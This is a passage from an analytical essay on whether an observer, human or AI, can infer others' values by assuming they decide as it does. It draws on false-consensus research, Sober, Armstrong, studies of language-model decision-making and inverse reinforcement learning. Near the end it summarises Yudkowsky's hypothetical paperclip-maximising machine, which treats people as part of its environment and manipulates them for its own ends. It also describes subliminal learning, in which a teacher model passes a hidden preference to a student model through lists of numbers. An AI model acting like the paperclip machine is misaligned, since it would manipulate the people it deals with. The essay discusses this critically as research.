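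Their paper is about consciousness, but the same approach could improve projection. Suppose the observer in the restaurant discovers why it orders the first dish when tired: tiredness stops it from comparing more than one option. It then knows to check whether tiredness limits other diners' comparisons in the same way, and can ignore whether they share its age or taste in food. The inference is now much better than a bare analogy, but it no longer relies on the observer's own case alone, because the observer has had to explain its own behaviour and learn something about other diners.

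### How common people think their choices are

People generalise from themselves, whether or not they are entitled to. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House tested this by asking 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, a pair of signs hung from the shoulders, and note how people reacted. Some boards said "Eat at Joe's" and others said "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive their course credit. After deciding, they estimated what percentage of students would agree.

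In all, 48 students agreed and 32 refused. Averaged over the two signs, those who agreed thought 62.2% of students would agree, and those who refused thought 67.0% would refuse.

| Sign | Students who agreed | Rate estimated by those who agreed | Rate estimated by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

The word "false" in "false consensus effect" is a little misleading, because students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign thought their choice was *less* common than it was. Ross and colleagues say the effect occurs when people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. At least one group must then be wrong on average, but the definition doesn't specify which.

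The effect also appeared in a questionnaire on 34 personal characteristics, though unevenly. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. The difference ran in the predicted direction for 32 of the characteristics, but only half passed even a lenient statistical test, and none of those concerned everyday activities such as playing tennis.

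FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found no evidence that the effect is larger when people make their own choice before estimating what others would choose. It should be larger in that order if the students with the sandwich boards were justifying a decision they had just made.

Ross and colleagues also asked the students to rate the personalities of two fictional people presented as earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. They added up how far the ratings on eight traits departed from average. Students who had refused gave the person who agreed a total of 139.7 and the person who refused 106.8. Students who had agreed gave the two similar totals, 120.1 and 125.3. Those who refused saw refusing as an ordinary response to the situation and agreeing as a sign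 of an unusual character. An observer that projects its planner likewise attributes any choice that differs from its own to different wants.

### Counting oneself as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students had done nothing irrational. Krueger and Clement (1994) report his argument in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. A person who knows her own choice has a sample of one from the population, and even a sample that small should affect her estimate considerably. Dawes (1999) gives the general reason. If any one person is more likely to make a choice when it is common in the population, then finding that one person made it is evidence that it is common. It makes no difference whether that person is oneself or someone else.

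The calculation is short. Let r be the proportion of students who would wear the board, and suppose that a student initially considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her estimate is then 1/2. She now discovers that she herself would wear it. This was twice as likely if r is 0.8 as if it is 0.4, so she should increase the weight of each value in proportion to r. Her new estimate is

∫ r² dr / ∫ r dr = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

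with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A student who finds that she would refuse should by the same reasoning estimate that 1/3 would agree. Two rational students who know only their own choices should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. In the sandwich-board study, the average estimates differed by 29.

Suppose the student then learns that 8 out of 20 other students agreed to wear the board. Under the same starting assumption, if k people out of n say yes, the estimate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Without counting herself, she would estimate 9/22, or 40.9%. Including her own choice would make the estimate 10/23, or 43.5%, if she agreed, and 9/23, or 39.1%, if she refused. Her choice therefore changes the estimate by about 4 points, compared with 33 when she knew nothing else. If she knew the choices of 100 others, it would change the estimate by less than 1 point.

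The figure of 2/3 depends on what the student assumed at the start. If she already knew from a large survey that about half of all students would agree, her own choice should hardly change her estimate. If she was certain that all students would make the same choice, but didn't know which, she could infer everyone's choice from her own, as scientists generalize from one sample of helium. How much an observer can infer from a single case therefore depends on how alike she already believes the members of the population to be.

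A single case cannot show how alike people are. Before a student decides, the probability that she will say yes is 1/2 if all students choose alike and nobody knows which way, and also 1/2 if students are evenly divided. Her answer therefore cannot favour either view. Dawes shows that an observer may treat its own case as evidence, but how much evidence it provides depends on an assumption about how much people vary, which the observer needs some other reason to hold.

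### When people rely on themselves too much

Krueger and Clement doubted that people's estimates came from reasoning like Dawes's. In one of their experiments, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed. They were then asked to imagine meeting one participant, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. Dawes's formula gives an estimate of 21/22, or about 95%, after twenty such people and no others. At that point, students who would have worn the board themselves estimated 66.7%, and students who would not estimated 51.8%. The two groups differed by 15 points, although by Krueger and Clement's reckoning one more person's choice should by then change the estimate by less than 5.

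Another 97 students estimated the proportion of blue chips in an urn after being told that every proportion was equally likely. Drawing one blue chip should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%, but three-quarters of them left it at 50%. Most thus ignored a sample of one chip, although people's estimates of others' choices did vary with their own. This is good evidence that people do not perform the calculation that would justify inferring others' choices from their own, even when their answers agree with it.

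In a different experiment, students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would. They then saw the answer of another student, apparently picked at random, and estimated again. One randomly chosen answer is as informative as another about what people in general think, but the students' own answers shifted their second estimates by 21 points, while the other student's answer shifted them by less than 10. When 122 students estimated agreement with 40 such statements, warning them about the bias, showing them the correct figure after each estimate, or doing both did not reduce their tendency to project their own answers onto others.

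Some of the extra weight may be justified. Someone who would happily wear a sandwich board may have friends who would too, so the two groups may differ in what they know about other people as well as in their own choices. Krueger and Clement call the bias "ineradicable" in their subtitle, but they also cite an experiment by Goethals (1986) in which it disappeared when people saw samples that reflected the true figures. The experiments do show that an observer should not trust its own sense of how far to generalise from itself.

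### When relying on oneself helps

Ignoring one's own case can be worse than overusing it. On any yes-or-no question, most people are in the majority, so most people who assume that the majority agrees with them are right. In Krueger and Clement's experiment with the 40 statements, students' estimates correlated only slightly with the true figures (0.07). The correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, so what little accuracy the students had came from projection.

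Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have predicted better by giving their own attitudes more weight. But 63% of those predicting consumers' attitudes gave their own too much weight, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses.

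Krueger and Clement's findings conflict with Hoch's less than they seem to. Krueger and Clement's students gave too little weight to information they had about other people, while Hoch's participants had to find their own information about the people they were predicting, and seemed to have trouble identifying it and using it consistently. A person's own attitudes are a poor substitute for data on twenty others, but they may be a better guide than her ideas about what consumers or husbands are like. They are also a better guide when the other person resembles her, but she has to know something about him to judge whether he does.

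### From one choice to a whole way of deciding

On this evidence, an observer may reasonably expect others to share its choices and tendencies, provided it gives up the expectation when data on other people contradict it. The bridge assumption, p_k = p_o, is much stronger, because it means that another agent shares the observer's entire planner. Suppose a planner consists of ten tendencies that a person either has or lacks, such as giving up on long forms or ordering the first dish when tired. If the observer starts out equally uncertain how common each one is, then after considering its own case it should assign a probability of 2/3 to another person matching it on any one tendency. If the tendencies are unrelated, the probability of a match on all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. The observer should expect to share six or seven of the ten with that person, without knowing which.

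This calculation is pessimistic because tendencies often go together, and the observer needs to share only those that affect the choice it is explaining. In the poker example, the only one that matters is whether Alice judges by the cards or by Bob's manner. An observer that judges by the cards, and has only its own case to go on, should be 2/3 confident that she does too. Its confidence that she wants the money equals its confidence that she decides as it does, so that is also 2/3, well short of the 90% assumed earlier. If there were five ways of judging a hand, and the observer had no idea how common each was, its own case would justify a confidence of only 1/3.

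For sandwich boards, the observer could improve on this by asking twenty other people. For poker, it could watch twenty other players in Alice's position and see eight of them call. But to use the formula it would have to count how many judged by the cards, and their calls don't reveal that. The observer would still know only its own way of deciding, so its sample would still be one. The expectation could in principle be corrected, but not by watching people play.

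The research on false consensus does not fill this gap, because it measures choices and attitudes. A student who finds it hard to say no might agree to wear the board and then regret it. Ross and colleagues would count her among the 48 who agreed, along with students who thought it would be fun. If she estimates that 62% of students would agree, her estimate does not show whether she thinks they would enjoy it or give in as she did.

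People may also make different choices because they understand the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger false consensus effects on questions that leave more room for interpretation. One student might imagine the walk around campus as a joke shared with passers-by, while another imagines strangers jeering. The two could equally dislike being jeered at and still choose differently. An observer who inferred their values directly from their choices would wrongly conclude that their values differ.

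In *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky come closer to studying how people infer values. They ask how people's own liking for the options affects their beliefs about how much someone else likes them, once they know what that person chose. In their example, a woman learns during an American presidential election that a colleague supports John McCain. She can tell that he prefers McCain to Barack Obama, but not whether he dislikes Obama or thinks fairly well of him, and her own opinion of the candidates might influence her answer. Ann and Ben faced the same difficulty with Dev. But when the woman infers that her colleague thinks better of the candidate he supports, she is already assuming that his choice reflects what he values.

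## Whether a shared origin justifies the projection

An observer's own case is good evidence about other people only if people are alike, and a single case cannot show that they are. A shared origin might show it, since all humans descend from common ancestors and may have inherited much of how they decide along with their brains. Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, works out when such a history justifies an inference from oneself to others.

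### What knowledge of oneself adds

Sober, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two inferences. In *behaviour-to-mind* inference, an observer infers someone's mental state from her behaviour alone. In *self-to-other* inference, the observer also knows that it is usually in a certain state when it behaves that way, and infers that she is in the same state. Self-to-other inference uses all the evidence available to behaviour-to-mind inference, plus the observer's knowledge of its own case. If Alice's behaviour were enough to show that she judged her hand by the cards, an observer would hardly have less reason to believe this after noticing that it judges hands by the cards too.

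Sober therefore thinks the central problem is the *incremental* one of whether knowledge of oneself changes what outside evidence shows about another person. He separates this from the *absolute* problem of whether the evidence justifies attributing one state to that person rather than another. He also sees no reason to think a purely third-person psychology is impossible. He replies that any doubt about whether science can choose between hypotheses that fit exactly the same observations applies to every science, not especially to psychology. But Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs are hypotheses of exactly this kind, so an observer of values has less outside evidence to rely on than an observer of thirst or pain, and needs more from its own case.

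One's own case helps with some questions but not with others. A person with a navel can sensibly conclude that other people have one, but a person who owns a purple bow tie should not conclude that they own one too, even though both have a sample of one. Sober explains the difference using the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that an observation supports a general claim only relative to some background knowledge. Given unusual enough background knowledge, even a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black. People generalise from navels but not from bow ties because they know roughly how people come to have them.

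Sober compares two minds to two urns of coloured balls. If the urns' contents are unrelated, even a thousand balls drawn from one provide no information about the other, but if they are related, a single ball may be informative. Sober concludes that the familiar complaint about generalising from one case is justified only if other people's minds are unrelated to one's own, which is a factual claim that needs as much support as its opposite.

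### Inherited and independent similarity

Suppose the observer and Alice behave in the same way, and either of two mechanisms, M or A, could produce the behaviour. The observer knows that it has M. Suppose also that their distant ancestors did not behave this way, and so had neither mechanism. If Alice also has M, a single evolutionary change could explain why both have it, because M could have arisen in a more recent common ancestor and been inherited by both. If Alice has A instead, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists generally prefer the history with fewer changes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal used this reasoning to defend attributing human-like mental states to closely related animals that behave as people do.

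Sober derives the preference for fewer changes from three assumptions about probability: that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no change is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they separate. It follows that the observer is more likely to have M if Alice has M than if she has A, so if the observer finds that it has M, this is evidence that Alice does too. This version of the argument is more useful for projection because it does not require the two to behave alike, and the observer wants to apply its planner to people who behave differently from it.

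Similarity that evolved independently does not support the projection. Biologists describe some social insects as making slaves, but this behaviour and human slavery have separate origins, so nobody should expect them to share psychological causes. Sober adds that the inference can fail even when the behaviour has a single origin. If the observer learns that Alice's brain produces the behaviour by different physical means from its own, a history in which both have M requires as many changes as one in which only the observer does. The parsimony argument also gives no support if their ancestors already had A, because a single change in the observer's lineage could then explain why only the observer has M.

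Descent is only one kind of common cause. Children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, although no gene makes them speak it. Students of the same teacher also tend to resemble one another. Alice and the observer didn't inherit their way of playing poker, but they might both judge hands by the cards because they learned from the same book. Sober turns the problem of other minds into a search for common causes like these.

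### How much a common ancestor is worth

Sober's argument shows only that a mechanism is more probable in someone else if the observer has it too. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), he criticises de Waal for treating the more human-like account of chimpanzees as the more probable one. He makes the same distinction in *Ockham's Razor* (2026). The fact that humans comfort their young out of empathy makes it more likely, but not necessarily very likely, that chimpanzees do too.

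The size of the increase depends on history, as a toy case shows. Suppose a common ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and each of its two descendants, the observer and Alice, has since independently switched to the other mechanism with probability 0.1. Before the observer knows its own mechanism, the probability that Alice has M is 0.50. The two match if neither has switched (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both have (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so once the observer finds M in itself, the probability that Alice has M rises to 0.82.

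For a switching probability s, the probability of a match is

1/2 + (1 − 2s)² / 2.

If s is 0.3, knowing its own mechanism raises the observer's probability that Alice has the same one only from 0.50 to 0.58. If s is 0.5, each descendant's mechanism is independent of the ancestor's, and the observer learns nothing about Alice's mechanism by examining its own.

The observer in the poker hand can be 82% confident that Alice judges as it does, while an observer with only its own case to go on should be 2/3 confident. The relative advantage grows when several tendencies have to match. With ten unrelated tendencies, the probability of sharing all of them rises from less than 2% to about 14%. That is still far from establishing p_k = p_o, the claim that another agent has the observer's whole planner.

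The observer also needs a value for s. Sober acknowledges that to learn whether a mechanism runs in families, one may need at least tentative opinions about which other people have it. Finding that the behaviour runs in families is not enough, because a behaviour can be heritable when the mechanism behind it is not. He thinks relying on such opinions does no harm, because the incremental problem allows the observer to start with some beliefs about other minds. This seems right for pain but is less convincing for ways of deciding, because projection was supposed to provide the beliefs about how other people decide. Still, s is an ordinary fact about a population, and experiments could help estimate it, for example by changing Bob's manner while keeping the cards the same and recording which players change their decisions.

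### A shared way of interpreting people

Armstrong also appeals to evolution, but he thinks people have inherited a similar way of *interpreting* behaviour. He starts from an objection to his own theorem. When people estimate what others want by watching them, the others often confirm the estimate, and it helps predict what they do next.

His explanation is that each person has an *empathy module*, which takes behaviour as input and gives preferences as output. Evolution tends to reuse what it has, so these modules vary little between people. Let h_K be what others can observe of a person K, and let h′_K be K's history as K knows it from the inside. If E_H, E_J and E_K are the modules of three people, then roughly

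E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(h′_K).

Two observers, H and J, use their empathy modules to attribute similar wants to K, and K reaches a similar answer by applying the same kind of module to her own thoughts. A separate *prediction module* uses the empathy module's output to forecast behaviour. Armstrong finds it unsurprising that the forecasts are good, since the two modules evolved together.

Armstrong concludes that the theorem and the intuition against it are both right, because people share the assumptions that the theorem shows they need to infer preferences from behaviour. Some critics reply that these assumptions are obviously true, so preferences do follow from behaviour. Armstrong thinks he differs little from these critics. He accepts the assumptions too, but would say that people choose to accept them because they match people's intuitions, while the critics would say that the assumptions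 are true.

The difference matters more than he allows when K's agreement serves as evidence. If H's module and K's module come from the same source, K's confirmation is not an independent check on H's reading, because both modules may share the same errors.

Armstrong's account also supports a different kind of projection from Sober's. A careful shopper and an impulsive one have different planners, yet both may regard buying sweets on impulse as a lapse. Their empathy modules are alike in this respect, so they share a values-rationality split even though they decide differently. If people's modules are as similar as Armstrong supposes, an observer can expect others to draw the line between values and errors roughly where the observer does, even when "others decide as I do" is false. This expectation is factual and surveys could test it, but it does not imply that the line is in the right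 place.

### Where the modules fail

According to Armstrong, the modules work well only in typical situations. He expects them to fail for people who can modify themselves at will, for AI systems, and for mergers of the two. Seventh-century China is still typical compared with all the minds that could exist, but he considers it less typical than the universe of *Star Trek*. Most *Star Trek* aliens are exaggerated modern humans, whereas people in seventh-century China would have thought about hierarchy and good behaviour in very unfamiliar ways.

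Armstrong applies this to a program that detects clickbait, headlines that people click on but do not really want to read. Programmers collect examples, train a neural network on them and adjust it until the results look reasonable. When they pick the examples and judge the results, they use their own empathy modules to decide what readers want. Armstrong does not object, provided they recognise this. But he doubts that the program will handle unusual cases well, because the programmers gave it their verdicts but not the process that produced them.

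The same modules lead people to see motives where there are none, in the weather, the stars and the stock market. Armstrong treats this as the opposite of dehumanising people, and suggests that a weaker module would make people less inclined to attribute wishes to the wind but more inclined to misread other humans. Sober finds a similar trade-off in the study of animals. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised researchers to explain an animal's behaviour by a lower mental faculty whenever one would do. Following this advice makes researchers less likely to credit animals with abilities they lack, but more likely to deny them abilities they have.

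A commenter doubted that dehumanising is a failure of interpretation, since a prison guard may feel nothing for the prisoners and still recognise that one is trying to escape. Armstrong replied that he meant errors of interpretation, such as seeing a rival group as united and deliberately evil when its members disagree.

The same commenter also questioned whether understanding motives requires a special module. People learn what a doorknob is from examples, and aliens with different drives and biases might learn what human motivation is in the same way, from ten clear examples and plenty of footage of human life. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, however vague the category, while motives are interpretations that observers apply to agents. The commenter seems right that an interpretation can come to be shared through teaching as well as through common descent. But people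 would have to label the examples, so the aliens would learn the interpretation from humans rather than discover it themselves.

### What AI systems share with people

Language models are in much the same position as these aliens, because they learn from text in which people constantly describe what they and others want. Sober, writing long before such models existed, thought that an inference from oneself to a computer was probably unjustified. People and computers have no common ancestors, and the fact that people build computers to produce certain behaviour is no reason to expect human-like mechanisms inside them. He recommended judging computers only by inference from behaviour to mind.

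Training on human writing weakens the first of these reasons, since Sober accepts that teaching can be a common cause, but it leaves the second largely intact. A child who learns Korean from her parents also has a brain like theirs, whereas a language model has only the text, and its training favours whatever internal process predicts that text well. The model might therefore copy people's behaviour closely while its mechanism depends very little on theirs, as in the toy case when s is close to 0.5. The resemblance would then be more like that between traits that evolved independently than that between inherited ones.

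Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments, illustrates this possibility. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, report that its training data included over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that it outperformed specialised models of each task, but they consider it a step towards a model of human behaviour without human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can perform the same function by entirely different mechanisms, so matching outputs cannot show that Centaur thinks as people do. These objections show only that Centaur's success at prediction does not settle whether its mechanisms differ from those of people.

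Some evidence suggests that training on text copies more than surface behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters can show those characters' traits when acting as an AI assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant's traits. This suggests that a model represents human characters and its assistant character in overlapping ways. This view fits the *Persona Selection Model* of Marks and colleagues (2026), which holds that a language model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models represent emotions just as clearly before this later training as after it.

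If a model has to predict what a character will say next, it helps to represent what that character wants. The model could learn to do this without making its own choices the way people do. A language model may therefore resemble people more in how it interprets choices than in how it makes them, though these studies do not test that directly.

### Whether language models decide as people do

Studies that directly compare language models' decisions with people's have mostly found differences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three standard psychological tasks to five language models and to 360 people, 120 for each task. In one, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards and must learn which decks pay best in the long run. All five models did better than people. Li and colleagues also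 fitted a standard model of learning to the choices and found that every language model was more consistent than people in picking the option it had learned to value most.

In another task, players bet on which of two colours of box hid a coin. People bet little when the odds were close to even and much more when the odds were good. The language models varied their bets less, and two staked about 90% whatever the odds. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But the consistency Li and colleagues measured plays the same role as β in the tea example, and a model that assumed others were as consistent as it is would underestimate how much people care.

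*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested newer models for a mechanism proposed in economics, in which people first categorise a purchase and then pay attention to different things depending on the category. In an organic farm shop, someone may think of jam as a luxury and care more about its quality and less about its price. In a convenience store, she may think of the same jam as a staple and attend to the price. Sun and colleagues asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, with cues that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase.

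The models' choices shifted as people's do. On average, a model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested a treat. To find out why, Sun and colleagues then varied prices and quality slightly, using the ten models for which they could measure this. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes the buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, about as many as if each sensitivity had moved up or down at random. Another 62% showed only one change, and 12% showed neither.

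Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people use different mechanisms. The evidence is good but indirect, because they took the human pattern from a theory and earlier studies and did not ask people the same questions. They also note that their method can reveal a difference more easily than a similarity, since behaviour that matched the theory could have come from another process.

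Studies of risky choices also suggest that a formula can fit both people and language models without describing the same tendencies in both. *Prospect theory* is a model of how people choose between gambles, and one of its parameters measures *loss aversion*, how much more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of the theory described the choices of eight out of nine language models better than the alternatives did. But the loss-aversion parameter ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally, so the models showed no consistent loss aversion. In Li and colleagues' card task, four of the five models reacted more strongly to losses than people did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance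 and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), a study of how 28 language models value a gamble with an infinite average payout, likewise concludes that human-like caution can arise without a human-like way of deciding.

An AI system has better grounds for projecting onto closely related systems. Two copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so s is effectively zero. Different instructions can still make the copies behave differently. Research on *subliminal learning* gives some idea of how much closeness matters. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference for some animal, have it generate lists of numbers, and train a "student" model on the lists. The student can acquire the preference even though the lists never mention animals.

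Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did, and by how much. These are the results for pairs of Pythia models:

| Teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
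|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In both families, the preference passed most easily between copies. Among the Pythia models, sharing starting weights helped far more than seeing the same data in the same order, but among the OLMo models it helped no more than sharing training data. These results concern how readily one model picks up another's quirks, which is only loosely related to whether they decide alike. The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student model's weights instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues observed it under those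 conditions. Still, the experiments suggest that models trained on the same text can differ in ways that depend on where each started, and people and language models have no common starting point.

### Predicting others without projecting

An AI system may not need to project at all. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that people understand one another through their own brains because they have no practical alternative. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but each person can use their own as a hypothesis about someone else's, since the two are very similar. He says an AI system could instead build a separate model of the other mind, using different algorithms if those worked better, without becoming like that mind.

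His example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips and has to deal with people to do so. It treats them as part of its environment, predicts how they will react to stimuli, and does whatever makes them more useful to it. It doesn't use the bridge assumption, so it avoids the mistakes that come from assuming that people decide as it does.

The paperclip machine also does not need an account of what people value, because predicting their reactions is enough for its purpose. A machine meant to give people what they want would need more than predictions. Even a perfect model of Alice would give it only what Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has, which is a complete description of her behaviour or, at most, her algorithm with the parts unlabelled. To work out from this whether she wants the money or Bob, the machine would still need a values-rationality split, which it would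 have to take either from its own case or from somewhere else.

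## What goes wrong when the other agent decides differently

An observer that assumes others decide the way it does will misread the values of those who decide differently. The size of the error is hard to measure in people because nobody can look up what they really value. It is easier to measure in artificial agents because researchers give them their goals and can compare those with the goals an observer infers. Theorists have also worked out which differences between two planners distort the inferred values and which are harmless.

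### An agent that uses its own policy to interpret another

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work much as simulation theory says people do. Each agent is a neural network that takes in the state of a game, its own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives each possible action a probability. To infer the other player's goal, the agent assumes that the other player chooses actions as it does. It runs the same network with the roles exchanged, taking the other player's position and guessed goal as its own. It then adjusts the guess, usually ten times per move, to make the other player's last move more probable.

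In one of the three test games, two players have ten moves each to collect coins of three colours. Each player has a colour that the other cannot see. Both earn the square of the number of coins collected in each of these two colours and lose the square of the number collected in the third. The agents collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour, though fewer than in their own. None of three comparison agents learned to tell the partner's colour from the third. Two of these had learned to predict the partner's next move and were right about half the time, so learning to predict moves was not enough to identify the partner's goal.

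In another game, two players compete for ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. The projecting agents won about 75–80% of games against the comparison agents, which won 15–20%. An agent that knew its opponent's recipe beat them by a wide margin. In the last game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. Projection helped less there, because an agent could interpret its partner only after learning to play both roles itself. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

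The other players differed little from the agents that interpreted them. They had trained on the same game for the same rewards, and in the recipe game every kind of agent could complete about 90% of recipes when nobody competed for the ingredients. Depending on the game, the only possible goals were three colours, four recipes or five doors, and the agents had practised pursuing them. No agent could have the goal of avoiding its colour, so the sign-flipped account was never a candidate. Raileanu and colleagues leave to future work the case where the other player is not "just like the self".

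### Translating the other agent's situation

Another way to project is to apply one's own values to the other agent's situation. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTE*, object that this assumes the other agent wants the same things. They give the example of someone who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice, and sees another person enjoying liquorice. She can understand the enjoyment by imagining that the other person is eating chocolate.

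Their system, EMOTE, does this in three steps. A network called the Imagination Network takes the scene as the other agent sees it and produces an altered version. Training pushes it to meet two requirements: the learner's own best action in the altered scene should be the action the other agent took, and the altered scene should stay close to the original. A copy of the learner's value function then evaluates the altered scene. If T is the translation and Q is the total reward an agent expects from taking action a in state s, then

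Q_k(s, a) ≈ Q_o(T(s), a).

Finally, the system works out the reward for each action by subtracting the value of what comes next:

R_k(s, a) = Q_k(s, a) − γ max Q_k(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is the weight on the future. If T changed nothing, the other agent would simply receive the learner's own values.

The translation lets the learner recognise wants it does not share. It assumes that the two agents are *analogous*, meaning that for everything one of them values, the other values something to a similar degree. Senadeera and colleagues count it as an advantage that EMOTE infers a single reward function where behaviour alone allows many. But the single answer comes from the assumption, which copies the strength of the learner's wants onto the other agent. If Ann interpreted Dev this way, she would conclude that his favourite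 drink matters to him about as much as tea matters to her. She could not use that conclusion to decide which of them should have the last cup.

The translation also leaves the learner's planner unchanged. Suppose a learner that always chooses well watches the tired diner order the first dish on the menu. The Imagination Network would search for a slightly altered menu on which the learner would also order the first dish, and would find one by moving the learner's favourite to the top. The system would then infer that the diner likes the dish they ordered. A flexible enough translation could make almost any error look like a preference.

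Senadeera and colleagues did not test this, because the agents their learner watched followed fixed policies and were good at getting what they wanted. In one game, the learner collects pellets of its own colour while two other agents collect theirs. The game gives it no reward for eating their pellets, but it may eat some while taking a short cut. The researchers rewarded it partly according to the rewards it inferred for the other two, so a learner that inferred those rewards correctly should have eaten fewer of their pellets.

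| Learner | Games won | Pellets taken from one agent | Pellets taken from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 95% | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| EMOTE, translating feature by feature | 93% | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, translating the whole scene | 93% | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Older method without projection (relative entropy) | 94% | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Translation written by hand | 91% | 1.75 | 1.08 |

EMOTE made the learner more considerate, and one version did as well as a translation the researchers wrote themselves. But each pellet count has a margin of about 0.3, and the older method did about as well as EMOTE without using the learner's own case. EMOTE's advantage was clearer in the rewards it inferred. Both versions inferred that the other agents liked their own pellets, which the older method did not do consistently.

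A learner can also help for the wrong reason. In another game, one of the other agent's pellets lies behind a door that only the learner can open, by stepping on a button in front of it. A learner that ignored the other agent opened the door in 9% of games, and one with a hand-written translation did so in 19%. Learners with EMOTE opened it in 38% or 40%, depending on the version. The Imagination Network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets, because the other agent headed for the door much as the learner heads for pellets. But the other agent could not use the button and wanted the pellet behind the door. The misreading may even have made the learner more helpful, since the hand-written translation treated the button as bare floor.

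Senadeera and colleagues expect EMOTE to fail when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have little in common with them, for example when one agent collects objects and the other explores.

### When the planner is wrong

Shah and colleagues used simulated agents to test what happens when an agent's goals are simple but the observer is wrong about how it plans. They applied their exact model of a perfect planner to agents that planned perfectly, to agents with various biases, and to versions of each that chose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The table gives the percentage of the available reward that the method recovered.

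| How the agent really plans | Reward recovered, no randomness | Reward recovered, with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Does not foresee that nearby rewards will tempt it | 96.1% | 47.7% |
| Foresees temptation and avoids it | 96.7% | 48.0% |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Underestimates the risk of slipping | 97.5% | 8.7% |
| Overestimates the risk of slipping | 98.9% | 92.1% |

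The biases did surprisingly little damage on their own. To explain a similar result, Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent reveals where the best square is by eventually reaching it, however odd its route. Randomness did far more harm for most agents, presumably because an observer that expects no slips treats every stray step as a sign of what the agent wants. But it made little difference for two of the six types, so the harm depends on the details of the mismatch as well as its size.

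Wrongly modeling an agent as random usually lost less reward than wrongly modeling it as a perfect planner. A network that had learned to model agents as random recovered 71–77% of the reward from agents that did not choose randomly, while one that had learned to model them as perfect planners recovered as little as 7% from agents that chose randomly. An observer that overlooks its own errors, as people with a bias blind spot do, is therefore likely to make the worse mistake when it assumes others decide as it does.

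An agent's errors can even help the observer, if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour does not show which of two rewards is larger. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) summarises the result as showing that an observer who knows how an agent is irrational can infer the agent's reward more accurately than it could from a perfect planner.

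### Which differences are harmless

Projection doesn't require two agents to decide in exactly the same way. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly how far the agents' planners can differ. To apply the result, one must first decide which reward functions count as equivalent, for example those that rank all possible policies in the same order.

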